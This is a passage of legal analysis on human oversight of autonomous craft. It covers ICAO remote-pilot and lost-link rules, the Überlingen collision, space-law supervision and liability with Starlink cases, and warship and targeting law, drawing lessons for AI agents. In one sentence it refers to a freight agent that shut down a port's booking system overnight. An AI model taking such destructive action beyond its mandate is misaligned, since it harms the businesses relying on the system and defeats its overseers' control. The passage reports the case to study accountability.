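Annex 2 gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot-in-command is responsible for following the rules of the air, whether or not they are handling the controls, and may depart from those rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary. They can refuse an air traffic controller's instruction if they believe it would endanger the aircraft. This authority consists of judgement and responsibility, so a pilot can in principle exercise it remotely.

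Extending the rules to remote pilots took several amendments. Article 32 of the Convention requires pilots to hold licences, but the 2015 study concluded that it covers only pilots on board. ICAO had already amended Annex 2 in 2012 to require licences for remote pilots. By the same reasoning, states' treaty duty to recognise each other's pilot licences does not extend to remote pilots, so the study suggested a separate standard on recognition.

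Under the new operating rules, one of the remote pilots acts as remote pilot-in-command. States are adding this to their national law. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), for example, has a section on the duties of the remote pilot-in-command.

A harder problem is whether someone who merely watches an automated flight is its pilot. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered this in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026). It recommends keeping the current UK definition, under which anyone who oversees the aircraft and can change its course at any time is a remote pilot. It also recommends that remote pilots in commercial air transport have the same responsibilities as the commander of a crewed aircraft. Some companies proposed a lighter role of "flight supervisor" for someone who watches several aircraft and intervenes only in exceptional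 cases. The Law Commission rejected this for now because it could not clearly distinguish a supervisor from a pilot.

Under this definition, a company cannot escape a pilot's duties by automating the flight and giving the pilot another title, as long as that person can still intervene. Applied to the freight agent that shut down a port's booking system overnight, the definition would make the employee who could switch it off the agent's pilot, and an employee who went home for the night would have abandoned a pilot's duties.

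But it doesn't guarantee that the pilot can do the job. UK law specifically bans one person from piloting several aircraft at once only in the lowest-risk category of drone flights. The Law Commission leaves the regulator to decide whether to allow this elsewhere, and wants more trials to provide evidence. If the regulator allows it, one person could be fully legally responsible for more aircraft than anyone can follow. Of the four degrees of human involvement, remote piloting requires at least monitoring with the power to override, but the definition does not specify how closely the pilot must monitor.

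### Rules for a remotely piloted flight

According to ICAO, an operator needs three approvals for an international flight: a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate. The operator certificate is modelled on the one airlines hold. ICAO's Council created it in 2024 when adopting Part IV of Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft.

The *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) from ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, includes ICAO's description of how the system works. The report quotes rules on airworthiness and radio links that ICAO adopted in 2021, and a June 2023 draft of Part IV. A single example flight illustrates both. An uncrewed freighter leaves state A at night, crosses the high seas and lands in state D.

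The regulator certifies the aircraft together with the remote pilot station and the command link, the radio connection that carries the pilot's commands up and the aircraft's status down. If a satellite company provides the link, the draft requires the operator to have a service agreement with the company, approved by the state that oversees the operator. Before departure, the remote pilot-in-command must be satisfied that the link will be available for the whole flight. If the link is too poor for safe control, the aircraft must not take off.

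Halfway across, the station in A hands the aircraft over to a station in D. The 2021 rules allow this only if the receiving station can confirm that its link is good enough, and the first station must report the state of its link before the handover begins. The operations manual must set out the procedure and the exact words the pilots use. In an emergency handover, the draft requires the receiving station to prove it is authorised to take control, because an intruder could otherwise pose as the relief pilot. Only the remote pilot may end the link or authorise someone else to end it.

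Short interruptions to the control link are normal, so each flight has a "decision time", which depends on the airspace. If the pilot has been unable to manage the flight for longer than that, the aircraft enters a lost-link state and follows a route programmed before take-off. The pilot can update this route during the flight only while the link works. Under the draft, the aircraft's transponder must be able to send controllers code 7400, which means the link is lost, and the pilot must notify them as soon as practicable. Controllers know the procedure in advance and can clear other traffic out of the way.

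ICAO's description also calls for an automated system that manoeuvres the aircraft away from other traffic even when the link is lost, unless there is another adequate way to meet the remote pilot's duty to avoid collisions.

An aircraft that the rules call remotely piloted may fly for minutes or even hours with nobody able to intervene. The rules allow this as long as the aircraft behaves predictably. If it left its programmed route for a faster one, controllers could no longer plan around it. This requirement is a useful model for AI agents. An agent that loses contact with its supervisor should probably do less and follow a plan that others already know, even if it could improvise something better.

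### What Annex 6 Part IV covers

Part IV took effect in July 2024 and became applicable on 26 November 2026. Member states are expected to conform to its standards or notify ICAO of any differences. ICAO's *Annex 6* (2024) lists Part IV's subjects, which include flight operations, equipment, maintenance, remote crews, operations manuals and limits on working hours.

It applies to certified systems whose operators are authorised to fly internationally, so it does not cover a small uncertified drone that inspects roofs. It also leaves Article 8 in place, so the freighter still needs D's special authorisation even with all three approvals, although common standards should make it easier for D to agree.

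ICAO describes Part IV as a first edition and expects to add standards. Its 2026 work programme lists provisions on handovers between stations, instrument flight in controlled airspace and the human performance of remote pilots. The list may not accurately show what remains to be done, because it also includes defining the operator certificate, which the Council has already adopted.

The largest omission is aircraft without a remote pilot. Nearly every safeguard in Part IV depends on a licensed person who checks the link, accepts the handover and takes over again when contact returns. An aircraft designed to fly without such a person would not satisfy these rules, no matter how safe it was.

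### The autonomous aircraft category

ICAO's 2011 circular defines an autonomous aircraft as one that has nobody on board and does not allow a pilot to intervene in its flight. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so it covers a simple machine on a fixed course that nobody can redirect, but excludes an aircraft that plans its whole journey with AI if a pilot on the ground can overrule it.

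The circular and ICAO's 2015 manual on remotely piloted aircraft both excluded fully autonomous operations from their scope. Fiallos Pazmino points out that the manual also marked the definition as having no official status. Article 8 covers these operations and lets states authorise them, but ICAO has not adopted operating standards for them comparable to Part IV. A state that wanted to let an autonomous freighter land would therefore have to work out for itself what "so controlled" requires.

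Some pilotless passenger flights have already started within China. *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999* (Stovold and Wilson, 2026) reports that China issued the first operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft in 2025, for uses such as sightseeing. These aircraft are not necessarily autonomous in ICAO's sense, since staff on the ground may still be able to intervene by ordering them to land.

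Governments discussed AI at length at ICAO's 2025 Assembly but decided little. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025) records papers in which several groups of states asked the organisation to take a leading role. Singapore and Thailand proposed one of these, supported by Canada, China and South Korea. Other states thought it premature to develop a regulatory framework and wanted a strategic vision first. The committee "urged caution in being overly prescriptive at this early stage" and left the next steps to ICAO's Council. The committee also noted plans for a study of how AI might develop in aviation.

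The committee also sent the Assembly a draft resolution on innovation, which does not mention AI. Members had agreed not to name particular technologies, so that the text would not need to be amended often. Mexico Business News' *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety* reported that ICAO would set up a task force on AI to develop certification systems and ways of evaluating performance. The committee's report does not mention this task force. If it is set up, it would be a step towards rules but would not by itself permit autonomous flight.

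Legal work is moving at a similar pace. ICAO's Council put pilotless aircraft on the Legal Committee's programme in November 2018, according to ICAO's *Legal aspects of pilotless aircraft*. The committee's papers for its October 2026 session included one from the Secretariat on pilotless aircraft and one from the Dominican Republic on governing data and AI. At the 2025 Assembly, Kazakhstan had asked for a study group on liability for autonomous flights. Stovold and Wilson report that the proposal did not become a work item and see no sign that ICAO will return to it before the next ordinary Assembly in 2028. They describe ICAO's approach as gaining operational experience first and reforming the law later.

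This caution makes it hard for operators to gain experience of international autonomous flight, because they need rules that permit it. They will probably gain that experience from domestic flights instead, and the states that allow these first will strongly influence the eventual standards.

The Law Commission has gone further than ICAO in considering who would be responsible. It recommends moving some of the pilot's duties to the operator when nobody can intervene, and regards others as too uncertain to assign yet. If the UK permits aircraft to switch between piloted and autonomous phases, the Law Commission wants the rules to establish who is responsible before, during and after each change. That would be a sensible requirement for AI agents too, since many work alone for hours and then need a human decision.

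### When the pilot must follow the machine

The law does not always give priority to more human control. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone from two workstations, while some of his equipment was down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

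Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft, known as TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. These devices communicate with each other so that the two crews receive opposite instructions. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller, who did not know about the devices' instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren.

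Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. German investigators of the Überlingen collision found that the international rules and the instructions from operators and manufacturers were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do.

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. A pilot must now follow the device's instruction at once, even if a controller has ordered something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre opposite to the instruction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others the manoeuvre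 affects.

The rule gives a machine priority over a human controller, but only for a task that suits the machine unusually well. The devices have more recent information than the controller, and only seconds remain to act. They perform one narrow, thoroughly tested function. Most importantly, the two crews must follow a single coordinated plan, and a human who overrides one crew's part of it can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. The pilot still decides whether the exception for danger applies and, on most aircraft, flies the manoeuvre by hand.

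Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show the danger of reading more into the rule. Software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died. Regulators then required the software to compare two sensors and limited its power so that pilots could always overcome it. In that case, safety required stronger human control. The two responses are consistent because each gave priority to whichever had better information at the critical moment, the human or the machine.

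The Überlingen rule leaves less room for human control when the aircraft is remotely piloted. If the link is lost, the collision-avoidance system can't advise the pilot, so it has to fly the manoeuvre itself, and nobody can apply the exception for danger. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA (2026), asks who is responsible for flight safety when decisions move from controllers to systems on board. For the lost-link manoeuvre, the people who could have prevented a mistake are mostly those who designed, certified and programmed the system before take-off. A rule that covered only the remote pilot's actions during the manoeuvre would miss them, even though the pilot had no way to intervene.

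## Continuing supervision and liability for space objects

Space law makes states more directly responsible for private companies than shipping or aviation law does. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a state to authorise private activities in space, keep supervising them and bear responsibility for them. Articles VII to IX add rules on liability, jurisdiction and consultation, and a 1972 convention sets out who pays when a satellite causes damage. Governments agreed these rules when people on the ground commanded satellites by radio, but some satellites now plan their own manoeuvres.

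### Responsibility without proof of control

Article VI was a Cold War compromise. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, recounts that the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to keep it open to companies. They agreed that companies could take part if a state authorised them and took responsibility for their actions. The text makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out (United Nations, 2002). It also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

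On Earth, a company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if the state empowered, instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the conduct. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) explains that Article VI removes this requirement in space. If the freight company in state A had been running a satellite instead of booking berths, an injured state would only have to show that running the satellite was one of A's national activities, whatever A's officials had known or ordered. According to von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, the drafters assumed that only a few states would have the technology to operate in space and the means to limit the risks.

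The injured state would still have to show that the conduct breached an obligation. Scholars also disagree about the article's scope. On a narrow reading, a state is responsible only for ensuring that its companies comply with the Outer Space Treaty. According to the International Institute of Space Law, most writers think a state accepts full responsibility for everything its companies do in space.

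If the majority is right, a state that supervised a satellite company impeccably would, unlike a diligent flag state, still be responsible if the company broke the treaty. Supervision is also a separate duty, so a state that licensed a company and then failed to supervise it would be in breach even if the satellite never harmed anyone.

### What "continuing" demands

The treaty does not define continuing supervision, but it must mean more than checking a company before launch, since authorisation already covers that. States must supervise the activities of companies, and an official can do this by checking how a company tests its software and what the software did last month. The wording does not call for the most demanding reading, under which officials would monitor satellites live. That is also no longer realistic for the largest operator. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge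 a collision almost weekly* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous six months. An official reviewing each one, day and night, would have had 76 seconds on average.

Periodic reports are much easier to manage. SpaceX (2026) sends the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a report on its satellites every six months, as its authorisations require. But a manoeuvre made in early December does not appear until the following summer, and totals can be misleading. Starlink made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, well above the earlier rate. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered the level of risk at which its satellites move. A regulator who saw only the total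 could not tell whether more dangerous orbits or more cautious software had caused the increase.

Supervision may also require the power to order a change, and national laws differ considerably on this. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986, which now applies mainly to British operators working from abroad, lets the government issue licences that require operators to allow inspections, get approval before any intended departure from the agreed orbit, and immediately report any unintended one. If an operator breaches its licence, a minister can order it to stop the activity or dispose of the satellite. The approval condition would be unworkable for automatic collision avoidance unless the licence defined the orbit loosely enough to allow small changes.

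Under France's Space Operations Act of 2008, officials may give an operator instructions at any time, even without a breach, if they consider this necessary for safety, public health or the environment. They must consult the operator first unless the danger is immediate. The United States has no single licence for activities in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses the use of radio frequencies, and a third agency licenses Earth observation. Much of the supervision of a communications satellite therefore depends on the conditions of its radio licence.

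The French law seems closest to what Article VI requires. A government that receives reports but cannot order any change is not supervising. The state needs reasonably current information, a legal power to intervene and staff who know when to use it. Von der Dunk doubts that governments still have enough expertise to judge whether a company can operate safely, because private companies, particularly American ones, now attract so many of the best specialists. Of the four degrees of human involvement, Article VI requires advance authorisation and then supervision, but the state supervises the company and may leave the company to supervise the satellite.

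### Jurisdiction over a registered satellite

Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" while it is in space. As in the law of the sea, "control" here means legal authority.

Von der Dunk finds that this authority matters mainly on crewed missions. A state can control remotely operated satellites more effectively by regulating the ground station staff, who are on its territory. This argument is slightly weaker for a satellite that plans its own manoeuvres, because nobody at the ground station chooses the individual manoeuvres. But a government that wanted the satellite to behave differently would still order the company to change the software.

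If one country registers a satellite and a company runs it from another, the first country has jurisdiction over the satellite and the second over the people who can steer it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires supervision by "the appropriate State Party" but doesn't define the term. Most writers think it includes at least the state with jurisdiction over the satellite.

### The operator's state or the developer's

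AI can involve still more countries. The working group behind the International Institute of Space Law's report considered a communications satellite that one state operates. A company in a second state developed and maintains the onboard AI, which uses a cloud server in a third state, and the data centre is in a fourth. The group could not agree on which state had to authorise and supervise the satellite.

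One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible if developing AI for use in space counts as a national activity in outer space. That state is probably the only one able to supervise the maintenance and updates that the satellite's behaviour depends on. Other members preferred to assign responsibility to the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite, and opposed assigning it to a state merely for hosting the servers.

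It is doubtful whether writing software on the ground is a space activity. The report compares AI to a satellite's solar panels or cameras, and nobody expects the country where a company makes solar panels to supervise every satellite that carries them. But the manufacturer does not keep changing the panel after launch, whereas a developer that sends new software to a satellite in orbit takes part in running it, much as a ground station does. According to the report, operating a ground station would probably count as a space activity.

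Even so, the operator's state seems the better choice for supervision. Its licence can require the operator to test every update, reject any that fails and restore the previous version. If the contract lets the developer change the software without the operator's consent, the operator's state cannot properly supervise what it has licensed and should insist on a different contract. The host states have the weakest connection, because the operator could move the AI to another data centre without changing what the satellite does.

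The developer's state might still be responsible for what the developer does. Article VI refers to a single appropriate state for supervision, but it makes every party responsible for its own national activities. Von der Dunk reports a general assumption that these include both activities on a state's territory and activities by its nationals, though the working group considers the definition unsettled. Under this broad definition, a faulty update could make two states responsible, even if only one had to supervise the satellite.

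### Consultation and automatic manoeuvres

Article IX requires states to conduct their space activities "with due regard" to the interests of other parties. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' activities, it must consult internationally before going ahead. A state that fears such interference from another state's plans may request consultation.

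Governments cannot consult each other before every automatic manoeuvre at Starlink's rate. Doing so would also be dangerous, because delaying a manoeuvre could cause the collision it is meant to prevent. The article makes more sense if the planned activity is the constellation as a whole. A government could then consult others before launch about how the software decides to move, which satellite gives way and how operators announce their manoeuvres. It would have to consult again if an update substantially changed that behaviour.

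"Reason to believe" is also hard to apply to software, because a program can be set to react to very small risks. A common industry benchmark for an avoidance manoeuvre is a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. Starlink's automatic threshold is more than 300 times lower, according to *SpaceX за полгода выполнила 207 152 манёвра уклонения от столкновений Starlink* (Darth Sahara, 2026). If each automatic reaction counted as a reason to believe harm was coming, the most cautious operators would create the most duties for their governments, which would encourage less cautious software.

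Satellite operators depend on knowing one another's plans. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that in six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, but only about half of their operators shared flight-path data. SpaceX publishes its satellites' paths every hour.

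### Starlink and the Chinese space station

Two encounters in 2021 tested these rules. China's *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2021) reports that the satellite Starlink-1095 descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382 between May and June. China's Tiangong space station, with astronauts on board, was orbiting at about 390 kilometres. The station moved to avoid the satellite on 1 July, and moved again on 21 October to avoid Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously. China complained that it did not know Starlink-2305's "manoeuvre strategy" and so could not reliably estimate where the satellite would be.

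*The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (The Space Review, 2022) reports an independent analysis of public orbital data by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell. Without manoeuvring, the station and a Starlink satellite would have passed within about a kilometre of each other in July. The satellite also seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre at about the same time as the station, apparently without any contact between the operators. Two uncoordinated attempts to avoid a collision can cancel each other out, as happened when two aircraft collided over Überlingen. In October the predicted distance was less than a kilometre. Starlink-2305 does not appear to have taken avoiding action then, and may not have needed to, because the station had moved nearly nineteen hours before the expected pass.

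Between the two encounters, SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites could assess risks and plan avoidance manoeuvres without human input, while people kept an oversight role. The station's controllers were worried because they could not predict the satellite's path. They would have had the same problem if a human had steered it and kept the plan secret, so China's complaint did not depend on how SpaceX divided control between people and software. The rules for an aircraft that loses its radio link deal with a similar problem by keeping it on a route that air traffic controllers already know.

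China's note cited Article V, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, and Article VI, but not Article IX. Article VI let China treat a private company's satellites as a matter for the US government without having to show that the government controlled them. CBS News' *China slams U.S. after space station "close encounters" with Elon Musk satellites* reported that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of ignoring its treaty obligations, but Article VI does not establish a breach. Article IX probably offered the most promising legal argument, which is that flying near a crewed station without sharing manoeuvre plans shows too little regard for another state's interests.

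The US reply, *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations, 2022), disputed the danger. According to the passages quoted in The Space Review, US Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case, so it had no reason to send an emergency notification. The United States added that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact before the complaint. China's foreign ministry said that its authorities had emailed several times and received no reply. It also objected that the United States could not set the threshold for an emergency by itself (Zhao, *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*, 2022).

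Both governments may have been sincere about the risk. A predicted miss of one kilometre can be safe if both orbits are known precisely, but alarming if one side can't tell what the other will do next. NASA considers action when an object is due to enter a 4 by 50 by 50 kilometre box around the International Space Station. The exchange is therefore stronger evidence for China's position on the need to share plans than for the claim that a collision was likely.

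In February 2022 China began publishing its space station's orbit daily. Chinese satellites have since drawn complaints too. Bela reports in the *South China Morning Post* that Starlink satellites made 1,143 manoeuvres in 2025 to avoid one Chinese experimental satellite, Honghu-2.

### Damage on the ground

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object causes to another party. The 1972 Liability Convention supplies the details. As with registration, any state that had a part in the launch can count as a launching state, and each can owe the victim the full amount. Damage means death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property.

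A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. Suppose a satellite's avoidance software misreads a warning and fires the thruster for far too long. The satellite falls out of orbit, and a fuel tank lands on a farmhouse in another country. The farmer's government has to prove the damage and show which launching state's satellite caused it. The launching state is liable whether the operator on duty was asleep, pressed an override that failed, or had no override, and it cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI behaved unpredictably.

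As of November 2024, the only formal claim under the Convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It malfunctioned after its launch in September 1977 and came down over northern Canada in January 1978, scattering radioactive debris. Li reports that the clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only the extra costs caused by the incident, about 6 million, and did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

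Absolute liability does not guarantee full payment. Only states can bring claims, so a person who suffers damage would need a government willing to act. If the governments involved have not settled within a year, either can require a three-member commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that.

The Convention allows one defence to absolute liability. A launching state can reduce what it owes if it proves that the claimant's side caused some of the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It loses that defence if the damage resulted from its own activities that broke international law, including the Outer Space Treaty. A state that failed to supervise the satellite's operator might therefore lose the defence and have to pay more, but even good supervision would not remove its liability.

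Li argues that absolute liability is poorly suited to AI. It made sense when governments controlled their spacecraft and had nearly all the information about accidents, but it may be unfair when software acts independently and private companies publish more about their systems. Li also quotes Ioana Bratu, Arno Lodder and Tina van der Linden, who see no particular difficulty in holding a state absolutely liable for an autonomous satellite.

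They seem to have the better argument. Control was only one reason for the rule. Another was that the launching state exposed people on the ground to a danger they had not chosen, which is just as true when software does the steering. Proving what went wrong would also remain a problem, because a farmer's lawyer would find it harder to show why an AI system fired a thruster than that an engineer had pressed the wrong button.

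### Damage in orbit

If a space object damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". Von der Dunk explains that the two sides in such a collision have roughly comparable technology, so the claimant does not need the same protection as a farmer on the ground. The Convention does not define fault.

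A collision on 10 February 2009 showed how much that omission matters. Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had stopped working years earlier, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The impact destroyed both and produced around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. A public forecast that day had predicted that the satellites would pass more than 500 metres apart.

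Russia could not have moved its dead satellite, but it had left it in a busy orbit. Iridium's satellite could manoeuvre, but close approaches were so common that the company could not respond to all of them. No binding rule required Russia to remove its satellite or Iridium to avoid it, so a claims commission would have had little basis for judging either side's conduct. Neither government brought a claim under the Convention.

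Now suppose the satellite with the faulty avoidance software stays in orbit, but the long burn sends it into another country's weather satellite. Human control becomes relevant here, because the claimant would ask whether the company had tested the software on misleading warnings, whether anybody saw that the thruster was still firing, and whether the override worked. If the operator had ignored an alarm for ten minutes, the claimant would have a fairly strong case. If the burn lasted four seconds and nobody could have reacted, the claimant would look to the decisions people made before launch. The claimant would have to prove all this largely from the other side's records, since the Convention does not shift the burden of proof.

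If debris from the same collision falls on a third country, both launching states are absolutely liable to that country. They then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. Human control would not affect what people on the ground could recover, but it might determine which state paid more.

### Fault when software decided

Li warns that a launching state could argue it was not at fault because the AI made the decision. That state may have had no direct influence over the software, while the state where the developer is based does not become a launching state merely by supplying a component. A victim could then find that one state was not at fault and the other was outside the Convention. Li proposes widening the definition of a launching state and writing standards of care specifically for AI.

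The International Institute of Space Law's report describes two other positions. One is that an AI failure is like any other software fault, so existing law on defective products is enough. The other is that a system that learns and adapts is too unpredictable for those rules. The report also says that fault might lie in how people programmed, tested or deployed the system, but raises the concern that this may not be the fault of the state or of anyone for whom the state is responsible.

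That worry seems exaggerated when the operator is at fault. If the satellite is a national activity of the launching state, Article VI makes that state responsible for the operator, who chose the software and decided what it could do without approval. A company that puts untested software in charge of a thruster has made a human mistake, even if nobody knows exactly why the software fired it. Boutin similarly argues that the relevant conduct for armed forces is often the decision to deploy a system.

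The case is difficult when an operator has tested an update thoroughly but the foreign developer has concealed a known defect. The launching state could argue that it was not responsible for the developer and that the operator had done everything reasonable. Whether the victim could recover anything under the Convention would then depend on the definition of national activities, which is unsettled. The weather satellite's owner might still sue the developer in a national court.

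Li's proposal for standards of care would help more than the proposal to widen the definition of launching state. Victims can nearly always identify at least one launching state already, usually the one that registered the satellite, but they lack a way to show fault. Von der Dunk notes that no technical standard specifies how good an operator's equipment must be to avoid blame. A standard for AI could require tests with bad data, limits on how long the software may fire a thruster, and logs that the other side can examine. It should not treat human intervention as automatically safer, because an operator who overrode a sound avoidance manoeuvre and caused a collision could well be at fault.

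### Liability without control

A state can remain liable long after it has lost all influence over a satellite. If the owner sells the satellite in orbit to a company in another country, the launching state does not change. The International Institute of Space Law's report recommends that liability should pass to the new operator, who can manage the risk. The buyer can promise to reimburse the launching state, but a victim would still have a claim against that state under the Convention.

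Governments try to recover such costs through national law. Von der Dunk explains that states have a strong incentive to require reimbursement from operators because the Convention does not make companies liable. Britain requires operators to indemnify the government, and the United States requires launch companies to carry insurance up to set limits. Insurance protects victims and taxpayers but weakens operators' incentive to be careful, unless insurers charge more for badly tested software or unmonitored satellites.

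The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which covers oil spills from tankers, applies a similar idea directly to a private party. A tanker's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, so victims do not have to show that the master or crew did anything wrong. Owners escape liability only in a few situations, such as war or deliberate damage by someone else. The convention bars most claims against the crew, the pilot or the ship's manager, so victims know whom to sue. In return, the owner can normally limit its liability according to the ship's size. Larger tankers must carry insurance, and an international fund, financed by companies that receive oil, pays some of the losses above the owner's limit.

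Under the oil-spill treaty, victims can claim without waiting for a government to take up their case, and an insurer is there to pay. The Liability Convention sets no cap on compensation, which is better for victims of a very large accident, but they depend on a government to pursue the claim through diplomacy. Under either treaty, a person harmed by a self-steering machine could be compensated without proving who should have been supervising it.

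## Command of military craft and human judgement over weapons

The civil rules on masters and pilots mostly do not apply to the armed forces. The MASS Code, SOLAS and the STCW convention on watchkeeping all exclude warships, so a navy can send out a ship with nobody on board without asking anyone to certify it or its control centre. The 1972 collision regulations, however, apply to all vessels on the high seas, so an uncrewed naval ship still needs some way of keeping a proper look-out.

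Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the treaty to civil aircraft. Aircraft used in "military, customs and police services" are state aircraft. Classification depends on use, so a commercial drone becomes a state aircraft when border police fly it. ICAO's rules on remote pilots and lost links do not bind state aircraft, but a state aircraft still needs permission to fly over another country. Governments must also have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. Due regard does not require a pilot, so an air force could satisfy it by keeping an autonomous aircraft in closed airspace.

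Two other bodies of law do address human control in the armed forces: the definition of a warship, and the rules on planning attacks.

### Can an uncrewed ship be a warship?

Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry the external marks of its nationality's warships. It must be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

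An uncrewed ship can easily meet the first two requirements. The command requirement is only slightly harder to meet, because the article does not require the officer to be on board. An officer ashore who can give the ship orders is in much the same position as the master of a civil ship at a remote operations centre.

The difficulty is the word "manned". In ordinary English, a ship with nobody on board is unmanned, so on a strict reading it cannot be a warship until states change the definition.

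The French text of UNCLOS, which is equally authentic, has no equivalent of the English text's "manned". It requires the ship's crew to be subject to military discipline, and sailors who operate a ship from a naval base could well be its crew. The history of the definition also favours this reading. In 1856 the Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. The seventh Hague Convention of 1907 let states convert merchant ships into warships only if the ships had a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. States wanted the people who used force at sea to answer to a government, and a remote naval crew meets that aim.

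This is convincing for a ship that sailors steer from ashore, but less so for one that software steers for weeks while a duty officer reads reports. The non-binding HPCR Manual on air and missile warfare (2009) addresses a similar problem with aircraft. Its definition of a military aircraft includes one "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" by a disciplined crew, so the crew can meet this requirement by programming the aircraft before take-off. UNCLOS has no such wording, and a navy that relied on the same idea at sea would be interpreting the treaty very broadly.

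### What warship status changes

Warships on the high seas are immune from the jurisdiction of every state except their own. Article 96 of UNCLOS gives the same immunity to other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. A navy's uncrewed survey craft is therefore immune whether or not it counts as a warship, provided it counts as a ship. UNCLOS does not define "ship", and a two-metre underwater glider may not be one.

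In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American glider that was gathering ocean data off the Philippines. The Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel and demanded its return. China described it as an unidentified device that might have endangered shipping. China returned the glider five days later, and neither government had to decide whether it was a warship.

Warship status matters more in wartime. By long custom, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking enemy vessels or stopping neutral merchant ships to search for contraband. If an uncrewed ship is not a warship, a navy needs another legal basis for attacking with it. It can treat the craft as a weapon, or as equipment of the crewed warship that launches and controls it. That works for a small boat but hardly for a large ship that leaves port alone and is controlled from land. Denying such a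 ship belligerent rights would be odd, since the officer commanding it could lawfully order the same attack from a coastal battery.

Navies have mostly worked around the problem. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) treats uncrewed craft on exclusively government, non-commercial service as immune, which avoids the argument about crews in peacetime. In May 2022 the US Navy put its experimental uncrewed ships into a division with its own commanding officer. Each ship therefore has an officer who answers for it, which is the part of Article 29 that is easiest to satisfy from ashore. No international court has ruled on how the rest of the article applies to uncrewed ships.

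### People who plan and decide attacks

For weapons, the law looks to the people behind an attack, wherever they are. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under Article 57 they must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
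- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

If there is doubt whether a building such as a school or a house is in military use, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is not.

"Feasible" is open to interpretation. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it defined the word as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. Customary law still requires them to take feasible precautions, but governments disagree about some of the details.

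None of these rules requires a person to watch a weapon until it strikes. Artillery is lawful even though a gunner cannot recall a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while the facts the gunner relied on are still fresh. If software may choose the moment and the target over several hours, a school bus could arrive in the second hour. The person who launches the weapon therefore has to judge in advance everything that might plausibly happen while it operates. The longer it operates and the larger the area, the less anyone can verify beforehand. Limits on time and area can partly substitute for the ability to recall the weapon, but only if the planners know the place well.

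The law of armed conflict thus accepts advance authorisation, one of the four degrees of human involvement, but sets demanding requirements for it. A commander cannot delegate to a weapon the judgement of whether harm would be excessive, because the law places that duty on people.

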